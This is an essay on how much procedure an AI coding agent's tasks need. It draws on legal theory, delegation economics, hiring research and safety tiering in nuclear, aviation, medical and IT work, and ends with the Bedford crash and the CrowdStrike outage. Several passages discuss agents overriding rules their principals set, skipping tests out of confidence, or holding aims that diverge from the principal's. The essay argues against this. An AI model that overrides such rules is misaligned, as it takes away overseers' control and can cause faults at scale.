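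Schauer also notes that making an exception to a rule seems to claim less authority than extending it. Letting a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "No dogs" sign seems more modest than using the sign to exclude a bear, although he warns that this impression depends on which misuse of official power one fears more. For an AI agent, making an exception usually claims more authority, because the rule restricts the agent itself. An exception removes a protection that the principal chose, whereas an extension such as reading an extra file takes a minute and seldom needs anyone's permission. Version 6.3.0 of Superpowers had this asymmetry, since the agent could move a task to a heavier tier but never to a lighter one.

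### The gap between the rule-maker and the rule-follower

An agent may consider everything, including the general value of having rules, and still conclude that it should skip a step. Schauer thinks it may be rational for the agent to skip the step and also rational for the principal to stop it, which he calls the asymmetry of authority. The principal decides before any particular task arises, expecting that some agents will be confident and wrong.

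In *The Gap*, a reply to Schauer, Larry Alexander (1991) argues that the conflict is unavoidable. A rule may be best without an exception, even if breaking it is sometimes right, because people would misapply the exception too often. He accepts the odd result that it may be good to punish someone who broke such a rule for a good reason.

As a compromise, Schauer proposes punishing only the violations that turn out badly, but punishing those severely, so that a person would break the rule only when very sure. Alexander doubts that this would prevent enough mistakes, and thinks people would hesitate to punish someone who was wrong in good faith. An agent that is sure but mistaken is a difficult case for this approach, because a severe penalty deters only those who think they might be wrong. The punishment also comes only after harm has occurred, which makes it a poor way to manage million-unit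 faults.

Alexander later wrote several articles with Schauer. In *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One* (2026), published after Schauer's death, Alexander says the issues their joint work raised remain unresolved.

His point about how to write rules is more immediately useful. An instruction to follow a rule unless the reasons for following it are outweighed has almost no value as a rule, since whoever follows it has to weigh all the reasons anyway. "Read the dependent code unless the change is trivial" has this defect because it depends entirely on the agent's judgement of what is trivial. "Unless the change affects only comments" is a better exception because the agent can apply it without estimating difficulty, and an engineer can check whether the agent applied it correctly.

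*The Deceptive Nature of Rules* makes a related distinction between a serious rule, which has to replace any further thought about what to do, and a rule of thumb, which is only advice. Many instructions to coding agents are rules of thumb, even though they are written in capital letters. If the principal wants to prevent the agent's individual errors, advice will prevent only those the agent already suspects.

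Schauer allows a middle position, which he calls presumptive positivism. A decision-maker follows the rule unless a quick glance reveals a very strong reason not to. Critics ask how anyone can know that no such reason exists without a full investigation, and Schauer offers the glance only tentatively. It is still a sensible habit for an agent deciding whether to do less, because the agent shouldn't spend ten minutes arguing against a five-minute test. But a glance is a much worse way to discover that a task needs more care, as the timeout change shows.

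### Rules, standards and the cost of deciding

Judging case by case takes effort, even when an agent would judge well. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content the legislator settles in advance, with standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", whose content a court works out afterwards. Rules generally take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because each person has to interpret them before acting and a judge has to do so again later.

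How often a task comes up is therefore central to his argument. If the engineers need 40 hours to study past incidents and write a good rule for configuration changes, and the rule saves 12 minutes of thinking and reviewing per change, the engineers recover those hours after 200 changes. For something the shop does twice a year, "use your judgement and tell us what you did" would take less time.

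This partly answers the objection about unforeseen cases. An author needn't investigate every possibility, and trying would be wasteful. Common types of task deserve a rule, and rare ones can stay under a standard until they are common enough to justify a rule. Kaplow also separates the choice between a rule and a standard from how detailed a law is. A rule may have many branches, and a standard can be very complicated to apply, so a principal who finds one rule too crude can add a category instead of handing the whole decision to the agent.

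AI agents reduce the effort of using both standards and rules. An agent can interpret a standard such as "take reasonable care" in seconds, so standards take less effort to apply than they did for people. Copies of a model may also perform the same kind of task thousands of times a day, so the effort of writing a rule is small per task. Reviewing the agent's decisions probably takes more work than either. An engineer can confirm from a trace that the agent ran the tests. To confirm that the agent was reasonable not to run them, the engineer has to work out what information it had at the time and how likely a fault was, which could take longer than running the tests.

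Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out what it requires of them. By this measure, "run the whole suite" is a better instruction than "test appropriately" for people and AI agents alike.

### Broken legs

Sometimes the agent knows something that makes the rule inapplicable. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that compares experts' predictions with those of formulas. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would lower the estimate.

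Meehl nevertheless defended formulas, and later research mostly supported him. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, report that when a formula and an expert use the same evidence, the formula's predictions about social matters are at least as reliable and typically more so. For example, one formula predicted auction prices of mature Bordeaux better than expert wine tasters did. But in the broken-leg case, the doctor has a fact that the formula leaves out, so the two aren't using the same evidence.

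The comparison suggests that an agent should depart from a procedure only when it has observed a definite fact that the procedure didn't take into account, and anyone can see why that fact matters. The broken leg was such a fact. "This change looks simple" is an impression that meets none of these conditions, and the engineers knew when they wrote the four steps that many changes would look simple.

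Suppose, though, that the agent opens the test configuration and sees that someone has replaced the stand-in bank with the real one. Running the tests would now charge real customers. Whoever wrote "Run the tests" didn't foresee this and would certainly not want the agent to continue. This is a broken-leg exception to the rule, and the agent should stop and tell the engineers. Or suppose the agent finds that no program has loaded the file it is editing since last year. The tests then can't reveal anything about the change, but the agent also has reason to ask whether the engineers meant a different file.

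As Meehl worried, people see broken legs too readily. Every case has some feature that the formula ignores, so a person who wants to overrule the formula can usually find one. It's true that no author can foresee every case, but that is too general to justify any particular exception. The agent has to name the fact that the author missed. Even then, it can usually report the fact and wait, because the engineers can recognise a broken leg as soon as the agent describes it.

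### Private information and different aims

Economists study the same choice as a problem of delegation. A principal can decide everything itself without knowing the details, or it can leave decisions to someone who knows more but may have different aims.

Bengt Holmström developed the theory in his 1977 doctoral thesis. In his model, the principal sets a range of permitted decisions and the agent chooses freely within it. The closer their aims, the wider the range should be. Suppose the right amount of checking for a task is anywhere from 0 to 60 minutes, with every amount equally likely. The agent knows the right amount but always prefers to do 10 minutes less. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the principal does best to set a minimum of 10 minutes and allow anything above it. If the agent prefers 20 minutes less, the best minimum is 20. If the agent prefers 30 minutes less,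 the best minimum is 30, and the agent will do only the minimum on every task, so the principal may as well fix the checking time at 30 minutes.

In this example, the principal benefits from a floor even though the agent never misjudges a task and only likes to finish early. Real agents may also misjudge tasks, and a coding agent might prefer either too little checking or too much. An agent that likes to over-check would call for a maximum instead. The objection about unforeseen cases is also weaker against a floor than against a fixed rule, because the agent can still adjust its rigor in response to surprises, as long as it doesn't go below the floor.

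*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows nothing about a proposal will often accept the recommendation of a better-informed subordinate, who then has real authority even though the manager keeps formal authority. A user who clicks through the tenth approval request without reading it is in the same position as this manager.

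In their model, a subordinate with the right to decide has more reason to gather information than one who expects to be overruled, but the principal loses control. It isn't clear that this benefit carries over to AI agents. A person may investigate more carefully because the decision is theirs, but giving a language model discretion over the step doesn't guarantee that it will read checkout's code. The shop would have to test whether it does. The warning about rubber stamps carries over more easily, and it counts against asking for more approvals, because an owner who approves a two-line summary has learned only what the agent put in it.

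### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, measured what happened when informed people could overrule a rule. They studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call centre jobs, and whose main worry was turnover. The median worker stayed 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training.

The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to use the rating alongside interviews and résumés but let them hire whomever they liked. The data cover almost 266,000 hires, including 91,000 made after the test was introduced, under 445 managers. Locations adopted the test at different times, so the economists could compare workers hired with and without it while accounting for differences between places and periods. Workers hired with the test stayed about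 25% longer.

Their model of the managers' choice has the same elements as delegation theory. A manager has private information about how good an applicant is, but also has personal preferences or mistaken beliefs. Either the information or these preferences and beliefs would lead the manager to hire a yellow applicant over a green one, so the way to distinguish them is by how well the hires turn out, not by the number of exceptions. If managers overrule the test only because they know more, those who do it often should end up with better workers.

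Managers who overrode the hiring test more often ended up with worse hires. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired, then divided the total by the most exceptions possible with those applicants. The average rate was 22%. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with a rate one standard deviation higher had hires who stayed about 6% less time. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from introducing the test.

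Managers who made more exceptions might have accepted shorter stays in exchange for better work, but they got no clear improvement in output per hour, which the data included for about a quarter of hired workers. Some managers might also have had weak green applicants to choose from, so the economists looked at higher-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The gap between passed-over greens and yellows was only 4%, and too uncertain to be strong evidence.

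The main weakness is that the economists saw hires but not job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and a yellow one accepted, the hire looked like an exception even though the manager had followed the test. The result held when they considered only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such cases should be rarer. No firm assigned discretion at random or banned exceptions, so the study doesn't measure what a ban would do. The economists also warn that managers' judgement may be worth more in skilled or complex jobs, and they cite studies in which it was.

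This evidence is indirect for AI agents, since hiring managers differ from language models and a bad hire is a different kind of error from a double charge. But it is strong evidence against the common argument that whoever has seen the particular case must decide better than a general rule. These managers had met the applicants, or at least read their résumés, so they had access to the unusual facts that could justify an exception. On average, their exceptions still appear to have done harm.

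Following the study's example, a firm can compare results across managers and restrict those whose exceptions turn out badly. Copies of one model don't vary in this way, so a firm that uses only those can compare types of task instead and withdraw discretion for the types where skipping goes badly. Hoffman and colleagues also mention later theoretical work by Alex Frankel, who found conditions under which a firm does best by capping the number of exceptions. In the worked example, a cap of 500 skips would force the first agent to choose among its 740 "trivial" tasks. This would help if the agent is less sure about the 20 that are actually hard, but would only waste time if it is equally sure about all 740.

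### When the agent is more capable than the author

An agent may already be a better programmer than the engineer who wrote its instructions. This weakens some of the arguments for rules considerably.

The argument from error is the most vulnerable to improvements in agents. Alexander asks how people too fallible to decide single cases could be trusted to write rules, and answers that the rule-maker must have either more expertise or better conditions for deciding. A highly capable agent may match the rule-maker's expertise. In the worked example, if the first agent failed on only 10% of hard tasks instead of 30%, the break-even loss would rise from 771 to about 2,300, and skipping would be right far more often. But people give better agents more important work, and if the loss from a fault also triples, skipping is no easier to justify than before.

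Even if an agent is more capable than the engineers who wrote its procedure, they may have worked under better conditions. They had a list of past incidents in front of them and no customer waiting, while the agent has one request and is trying to finish it. Being more capable doesn't let the agent know what is in a file it hasn't opened, or how much a double charge would cost the shop. The principal can easily fix some of this by giving the agent the incident records and the costs. With those records, the agent could probably write a better rule than the engineers did.

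When a more capable agent claims to have found a broken-leg exception, the claim is more credible, because the agent will notice more real exceptions and invent fewer. Capability also makes a standard easier to apply, but it may make the agent's use of that standard harder to review. An engineer who can't follow the agent's reasons for skipping a test can't tell whether the exception is brilliant or careless, and then the agent has real authority regardless of its instructions. In Holmström's terms, better information is a reason to give the agent a wider range of choices only if its aims haven't moved further from the principal's, and programming skill is no evidence that they haven't. Copies of a more capable model also still share its blind spots, so if the best model does most of the world's work, those that remain will affect more places at once.

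The argument from authority doesn't depend on error. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of 30 for senators. Schauer imagines Congress deciding that 35 would now serve the original purpose better. Even if Congress were right, he says, it wouldn't have the power to make the change by itself. In his book *Playing by the Rules*, he also defends rules as a way to allocate power among decision-makers. Similarly, the payment service's owner has the authority to decide whether a step can be skipped, even if the agent understands payments better and the owner would be foolish to ignore its advice.

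Schauer distinguishes applying a rule from revising it, and a capable agent can do a lot to help revise a rule without skipping any steps. Suppose it reviews 2,000 past changes that affected only comments and finds that the test suite caught no faults in them. It can send this finding to the engineers and propose an exception. They can check the count, consider what the record might miss, and change the rule for every copy of the agent at once. Until they do, the agent keeps running the tests on comment changes, which takes 5 units each time.

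## How do professions decide how much procedure a job needs?

Nuclear plants, aircraft manufacturers, IT departments and audit firms all have official schemes that require more procedure for some jobs than for others. Most of these schemes sort jobs into tiers before the work begins, and the person doing the job usually doesn't choose the tier. Auditors and doctors have more freedom within a job, but their professions limit that freedom through training, records and penalties.

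### Procedures with a label

The *Nuclear Professional & Standards Handbook* at Callaway Energy Center, a nuclear power plant in Missouri, sets three levels of use for written instructions. With continuous use, the worker keeps the text at hand, reads each step, does it as written and marks it off before starting the next. With reference use, the worker reads a whole section first and may do several steps before marking them off, but must still follow the written order. With information use, the worker may work from memory and leave the document in the office.

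How often a worker looks at the page depends on the level, but the worker must follow the instructions at all three. In *Interpretation*, a note on the wording of plants' operating requirements, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes "implemented" to mean "adhered to", so a plant that must implement a procedure has to carry out the actions in it.

At Callaway Energy Center, technical instructions are continuous use unless the plant has labelled them otherwise, so a missing label leads to too much care rather than too little. A supervisor can also move an instruction from reference use to the stricter continuous use. Kewaunee Power Station in Wisconsin printed "CONTINUOUS USE" on its emergency procedure *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection*, so operators didn't have to decide during an emergency how closely to read it.

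Callaway's staff can leave out a step by marking it "N/A", for not applicable. A worker can do this without approval if the instruction offers a choice, or if it begins with an "if" and the condition isn't met. Leaving out any other step requires a supervisor's approval and must pass six tests, including that the plant's current condition makes the step clearly unnecessary and that leaving it out won't change the result, create a danger or affect later steps. The supervisor has to understand the instruction or ask someone who does, check that the worker has recorded a proper explanation, and sign and date the approval.

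A supervisor wouldn't accept "this job is easy" as a reason to depart from the procedure, but might accept "this pump is out of service," because that is a definite fact about the plant that the supervisor can check by looking at the pump. It is the same kind of fact as Meehl's broken leg, but here a second person has to agree before the worker acts on it.

### Sorting by the worst outcome

Companies that write software for aircraft generally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011. Safety engineers work out what could happen if each part of an aircraft system failed. The worst failure to which the software could contribute determines its level:

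| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, usually with many deaths | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, with a significant loss of safety margin | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result for which the developer has to show evidence. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more of its objectives have to be checked by somebody who didn't do the work. Testing also becomes more thorough. At level C, the tests have to run every statement in the program. At level B, they also have to make every decision come out both ways, and at level A they have to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

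The difficulty of the programming does not affect the level. Ten simple lines of code that could bring down an aircraft are level A, while a complicated program for choosing films may be level E. If the two run on the same computer without protection from each other's faults, the film program must also meet level A.

Sorting by consequence doesn't protect against engineers mispredicting the worst effect, especially when their prediction relies on a person to step in. MCAS, a system on Boeing's 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down by itself. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had classed an unintended activation as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. In two flights that crashed, killing 346 people, a faulty sensor set off MCAS and several alerts, and the crews didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

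The US Food and Drug Administration's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) makes this reliance explicit. It covers software that companies use to make medical devices or manage their quality, but not software inside the devices. Its recommendations aren't binding, although the companies must validate the software they use.

The manufacturer assigns the tier, usually for each feature rather than for a whole program. A feature is "high process risk" if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. FDA tells manufacturers to consider failures that are reasonably foreseeable, "as opposed to likely", so a power cut counts even if it probably won't happen this year.

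One of FDA's examples is a feature that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If it delivers the wrong material, a qualified person should notice and reject it before anyone uses it, so the feature isn't high-risk. In a second factory, a similar feature is high-risk because it also checks the materials and no person looks at them first. The ordering software may be just as reliable there, but a mistake can go straight into a medical device. A company that replaces a human checker with an AI agent should therefore reconsider the tier of the work that the person used to check, even if that work hasn't changed.

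For high-risk features, FDA suggests scripted tests, with the cases and expected results written beforehand. For other features, it suggests letting testers use their experience to choose tests as they go. Even then, a named tester has to record the date, what they tested, what went wrong and why the software is acceptable. FDA allows either method at any risk level and notes that unscripted testing may suit some high-risk features better. This is sensible because a script covers only what its author thought of, while an experienced tester may look for the equivalent of checkout's 45-second rule.

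The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Management System* (2014) gives an even clearer example of two equally easy jobs with different stakes. It describes two systems that purify water by passing it through resin. One supplies a building's heating and cooling, and the other cleans the water that cools a reactor. Renewing the resin may involve the same basic technology in both. But a mistake with the reactor system could let resin into the core, so that job gets a more detailed procedure.

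Under the IAEA's approach, a low grade can also reduce how fully a requirement applies, but it can't remove the requirement. For instance, every facility has to train its staff adequately, but the content of the training can vary. Superpowers' rule that a simple task still gets a short design follows the same principle.

### A server update that stops being routine

IT departments make so many changes that they can't review each one from scratch. The 2019 edition of ITIL, widely used guidance for running IT services, distinguished three kinds of change. A standard change is a well-understood, low-risk change that the organisation has approved in advance. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. An emergency change, such as an urgent security fix, goes through faster assessment and approval.

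Suppose the online shop from the timeout example updates the operating system on its six web servers every month. The first update is a normal change. An engineer writes down the procedure and its risks, and the shop's change authority, meaning whoever has the right to approve changes of that kind, reviews them. The authority then approves the procedure as a standard change, under these conditions:

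- The update contains no new major version of any program.
- It has run on a test server for two days.
- The engineer updates one server at a time, after sending its customers to the others.
- The engineer can restore the old version within ten minutes.

From then on, any trained engineer can do the monthly update without asking for approval. They open a record, confirm the conditions, follow the steps and note the result. Under ITIL, nobody has to repeat the risk assessment unless the procedure changes.

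In the twelfth month, the update includes a new major version of the library that encrypts connections. The commands are the same and still take 40 minutes. The engineer has done this 11 times without trouble and would probably call it easy. But the update no longer meets the first condition, so it becomes a normal change. The engineer submits a request with a test plan, and the change authority asks the payments team to review it. Someone there remembers that one bank still uses an old form of encryption, which the new library rejects. The shop postpones the update until the bank has switched.

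The engineer only had to compare version numbers, which a script could also have done. They didn't need to know about the bank or feel any doubt. If the condition had been "the update is routine", the engineer would have gone ahead.

The four conditions can fail too. If a minor version had dropped the old encryption, the update would have met them all, and the shop would have lost its connection to the bank. The change authority could then withdraw its advance approval until the procedure includes a test of every bank connection. The shop would have had one failure, but every engineer would then follow the better procedure.

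Conditions about what a change affects are also safer than conditions about its size. If the shop pre-approved "changes to one number in a settings file", the timeout change would qualify, but it would go to review if the shop excluded all settings of the payment service.

Now suppose attackers are using a flaw that only the new library fixes, and the next review, on Thursday, is too late. Under the emergency process, an on-call manager might approve the update after an hour of testing and let the engineer finish the paperwork the next day. The stakes are higher than for the monthly update, yet the shop does less beforehand because waiting would leave it open to attack. The engineer still needs the manager's approval.

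There is reason to doubt that the heavier tier is worth the extra time and effort. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports from survey data that software teams needing approval from a manager or board outside the team released changes more slowly, and that their changes failed no less often. The survey can't show that approvals were useless, since companies with fragile systems may require more of them. But a board that knows little about a change will probably catch few of its faults. This is an argument for approving more types of change in advance and for getting reviews from people who know the system, such as the payments team, but not for letting the engineer skip the review of the encryption library.

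### Complexity, familiarity and confidence

Professions can consider a job's complexity as well as its consequences. In 2023, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued a shorter standard for auditing the accounts of less complex entities, such as a small family company. The standard leaves out requirements meant for complicated businesses, but an audit under it should give the same level of assurance as one under the full standards.

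Each country decides whether to allow the shorter standard and can set a size limit. The standard excludes listed companies, banks that take deposits and insurers, however simple their accounts are, because so many people rely on them. For other companies, the partner in charge of the audit considers matters such as the company's structure, its computer systems and how much its accounts depend on estimates. The partner decides whether to use the standard when accepting the audit, and has to reconsider if the company turns out to be more complicated. That decision is based on the company rather than on how easy the partner expects the work to be.

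The IAEA's grading likewise starts with significance and then adjusts for complexity, novelty, past performance and a high probability of an incident. The IAEA wants evidence of experience, such as similar designs that have worked in the field, and it doesn't count an organisation set up for a single contract as mature. In a draft safety guide, the IAEA (2025) writes that applying its recommendations to different facilities takes judgement as well as a graded approach.

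Familiarity with a task can also lower the required rigor. *Preparing to Assess Operations Procedures*, a 1996 US Department of Energy standard, calls for step-by-step use of a procedure when the task is complex, rare or high-consequence, or when the worker is in training or hasn't done the task for some time. Fully trained people who often do a routine task can leave the procedure open on the workbench and look at it when they need to, though they are still supposed to follow it.

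| Scheme | Who sets the tier? | Main criteria | When? | What makes it stricter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear procedure labels | Plant | Consequence, complexity, familiarity | Before the job | Supervisor's decision, or a worker out of practice |
| IAEA grading | Qualified staff with an approved method | Significance, then complexity and experience | Before the work, with later reviews | Novelty or a poor record, for example |
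| DO-178C | Safety engineers | Worst effect of a failure | During system design | Discovery of a worse effect |
| FDA software guidance | Manufacturer | Foreseeable harm to safety | Before use, and again after changes | Loss of a later human check, for example |
| ITIL changes | Change authority | Risk and fixed conditions | Before a type of change becomes standard | A condition that no longer holds |
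| Audits of less complex entities | National authorities, then audit partner | Type and complexity of company | On accepting the audit | Complications found later |

Several of these schemes sort jobs by both the consequences of a failure and its likelihood, which is estimated from the type of job, the design or the record of past work. None of the schemes has a tier for jobs the worker feels sure about.

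At Callaway Energy Center, a "gut feeling" that something isn't right is enough reason for a worker to stop work and call a supervisor. But the handbook lists complacency, assumptions and habit among the conditions that make errors more likely, so feeling confident doesn't entitle a worker to do less. Workers are also told to assess the consequence of a failure first and to take precautions against an unacceptably severe one, whatever its probability.

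Managers have more room to reduce requirements than workers do. A DOE order on how to run its sites lets line managers decide which lower-hazard facilities have to comply, considering the hazards, the consequences of mishaps and the effect on the site's mission (DOE, 2025). A site that leaves out a requirement has to justify the omission in writing. Managers make these decisions for a whole facility, not for a single check at the end of a long shift.

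### When the practitioner decides

The full auditing standards are a partial counterexample, because the auditor's own estimate of risk largely determines the amount of work. For each part of the accounts, the auditor judges how likely a serious misstatement is and how large it could be. If the stock in a warehouse seems low-risk, the auditor may count a small sample. If the company has lost track of its stock before, the auditor will count more and may come back at another time of year.

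Still, the international standards set minimums for the auditor's work, like the floor in Holmström's model. The auditor has to test every material category of the accounts directly, however low the estimated risk, and examine accounting entries for signs that managers have overridden the company's controls, even if the managers seem honest.

Auditors can also depart from a required procedure, but only in exceptional circumstances where the procedure wouldn't achieve its purpose in that audit. They then have to achieve the purpose another way and record the reason and the alternative. More generally, the audit file has to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did and concluded.

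The auditors who make these judgements have usually passed several years of exams and worked under supervision. Regulators inspect their files, and a careless auditor may face a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of their licence. Even so, US inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits examined in 2024. The inspectors pick many risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but this is still a poor result for a profession with so many safeguards.

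Medicine is a stronger counterexample. In a 1980 paper on clinical decisions, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed how a doctor could use the probability of a disease to decide whether to test for it. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is low enough, and should treat without testing if it is high enough. A test is worthwhile only in between, where its result could change the decision. The two thresholds depend on the treatment's harms and benefits and on the test's risks and accuracy, so stakes matter too, but the doctor's own estimate for this patient can justify skipping the test.

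The doctor normally makes that estimate after talking to the patient and examining them, and draws on medical school and years of supervised practice to do it. The doctor also has to keep notes, and if a missed disease leads to a lawsuit, other doctors may testify about whether a competent colleague would have ordered the test.

Liability can also lead doctors to order too many tests. In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits said they practised defensive medicine, which includes ordering tests mainly for legal protection. An AI agent has no licence to lose, and its principal usually bears the consequences of its mistakes. A principal who gives an agent as much discretion as a doctor has therefore shouldn't expect it to be as cautious.

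For some common decisions, medicine has replaced part of the doctor's judgement with a short rule. Under the Ottawa ankle rules, which Ian Stiell and colleagues published in 1992, a patient with pain around the ankle bones needs an ankle X-ray only if certain points on the bone are tender, or if the patient couldn't take four steps just after the injury and still can't in the emergency department. A 2003 review by Lucas Bachmann and colleagues pooled 27 studies with 15,581 patients. It found that the rules, which also cover the middle of the foot, missed fewer than 2% of fractures, and it estimated that using them would reduce unnecessary X-rays by 30–40%.

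The doctor decides to skip the X-ray based on an examination that takes about a minute, and researchers have measured how often that examination misses a fracture. The shop's engineers could look for a similar rule in their records of past changes, if they can also work out what a quick search would have shown before each change.

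## What happens when professionals skip steps on routine jobs?

Official tiers help only if people follow their steps. On routine jobs, people often skip some, usually without harm, so it is hard to learn how useful the skipped steps are.

### Locked controls at Bedford

A Gulfstream IV business jet has a gust lock, which holds the moving surfaces of the wings and tail still while the aircraft is parked. According to *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the crew should release the lock when starting the engines. A pilot should then move each control as far as it will go in both directions. This flight-control check takes a few seconds and would reveal a lock that the crew had forgotten to release.

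On May 31, 2014, two pilots at an airport in Bedford, Massachusetts, forgot to release the gust lock and skipped the flight control check. They had flown about 18,500 and 11,250 hours, and both had flown this aircraft for seven years. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no mention of a checklist in the 11 minutes before the aircraft reached the runway. The lock triggered a rudder message as they turned onto the runway, but according to the manual, the message required no action.

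| Seconds after brake release | Runway left (feet) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6,811 | The pilot pushes the throttles forward, but they stop partway |
| 9 | 6,442 | The automatic throttle comes on and moves them further |
| 25 | 4,112 | The co-pilot gives the call to lift the nose |
| 26 | 3,898 | The pilot says that the lock is on |
| 32 | 2,532 | One of them cuts hydraulic pressure to the controls |
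| 36 | 1,373 | They start braking |
| 40 | 326 | They reduce engine power |
| 41 | 0 | The aircraft leaves the runway at about 150 knots |

The aircraft went through the airport fence into a ravine and caught fire, and all seven people on board died. The lock should have kept the throttles almost closed, which would have been an unmistakable warning, but a design fault let the throttles move three to four times as far as Gulfstream intended. Even then, the crew could have stopped on the pavement if they had abandoned the takeoff within about 11 seconds of the pilot first mentioning the lock.

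The aircraft's data recorder held 176 takeoffs by these two pilots over nine months. They had done the full check before two of those takeoffs and part of it before 16. The NTSB concluded that the pilots were skipping the check deliberately and out of habit.

On the other 175 takeoffs the controls moved normally, so the crew must have released the lock each time, and a check would have found it off. The check was needed only on the day they forgot the lock. Suppose a crew forgets the lock once in 1,000 flights, and the check misses a forgotten lock once in 100. Always checking would then reduce attempted takeoffs with locked controls from one in 1,000 flights to one in 100,000, but the flights of a crew that always checks and a crew that never does may look exactly the same for years.

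The operator's manual required pilots to complete every checklist and said they could be dismissed for not following procedures. The company had passed two outside safety audits, though the second auditor didn't watch a flight. The chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing the rules, was one of the two men in the cockpit. When the NTSB applied the company's own risk assessment to the flight, the score was low enough that no further review was required.

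### How often other crews do the check

The NTSB suspected that this crew might not be unusual and asked the National Business Aviation Association to find out. The association's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews did only part of the check on 15.62% of flights and none of it on 2.03%.

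By this measure the Bedford pilots were extreme, since they skipped the check entirely on about 90% of their takeoffs. But partial checks were common, and the true rates across the industry may be higher. The data came from operators that record and analyse their flights, which only about 1% of business operators had a programme to do, and operators that volunteer for monitoring are probably more careful than the rest.

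The crash had little lasting effect on other crews. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80% before it and 1.47% afterwards, but was back at about 2% by the end of 2015. Partial checks hardly changed. The combined rate of missing and partial checks was 17.66% up to the NTSB's final report and 17.58% in the three months after it. If seven deaths from skipping this check didn't change the habit for long, a reminder in an agent's instructions may not do much either.

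Airline crews depart from procedures too. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights, and on 49% of them the crew intentionally departed from procedures at least once. Nearly all airline flights land safely, so most of these departures must do no harm. The NTSB also cites industry data in which crews who departed from procedures went on to make more errors. This doesn't show that the departures caused the errors, since a tired or hurried crew would probably do more of both.

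### How risky is a one-line change?

In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, Purushothaman and Perry studied about ten years of changes to one part of a telephone switching system, with nearly 2 million lines of code. They set out to test an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong. They write that engineers often believe the opposite and skip reviews and tests for such changes.

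They found that fewer than 4% of one-line changes introduced an error. The rate was about 2% when a programmer added a line and nearly 5% when a programmer altered an existing one, as the agent does in the timeout example. For changes of more than 500 lines, the rate was nearly 50%. The size of a change is therefore a useful sign of difficulty, which supports the case for lighter procedures on small changes.

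But a 4% error rate adds up over many changes. Nearly a tenth of the project's 72,258 recorded file changes were one line long, so 4% of them would be almost 300 errors. Purushothaman and Perry also mention a case where changing a single character cost a company $1.6 billion.

They say their result supports the usual practice of taking less care over one-line changes. This goes too far, because the project used code inspections, which they themselves give as a likely reason the error rate was so far below 50%. A team can't use an error rate from a project with inspections to predict what would happen without them.

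Their method probably also misses errors like the one in the timeout example. They counted a change as faulty if a programmer later fixed a bug in the same lines. If the shop's engineers fixed the double charge by editing checkout's retry rule, the change to the payment service would count as correct. The method can also count a change as faulty when the bug was already there, although they found no sign that this was common in a sample they examined.

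### The update that CrowdStrike didn't treat as code

The security company CrowdStrike makes a program called Falcon, which runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to Falcon. New program code went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to volunteers and finally to everyone else. The second kind, called Rapid Response Content, contained only settings that described new threats, and a program called the Content Validator checked them before release.

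In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that the company released 10 to 12 content updates a day and sent each one to all customers in one session. He explained that the company had not treated the updates as code because they were strictly configuration information.

On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and emergency call systems failed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not restart until someone repaired them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

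CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the program since February. The definition of one type of setting had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In every test and every earlier release, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read a 21st value. The July update put a specific value in that field, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The Content Validator had passed the update because it was also written to expect 21 values.

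CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the update without further testing: its tests in March, its trust in the validator, and the success of earlier updates of the same type. All four of those earlier updates used the wildcard, so their success was no evidence of how an update without it would behave. Likewise, thousands of successful timeout changes are no evidence of how a change will go at a shop with a 45-second retry rule.

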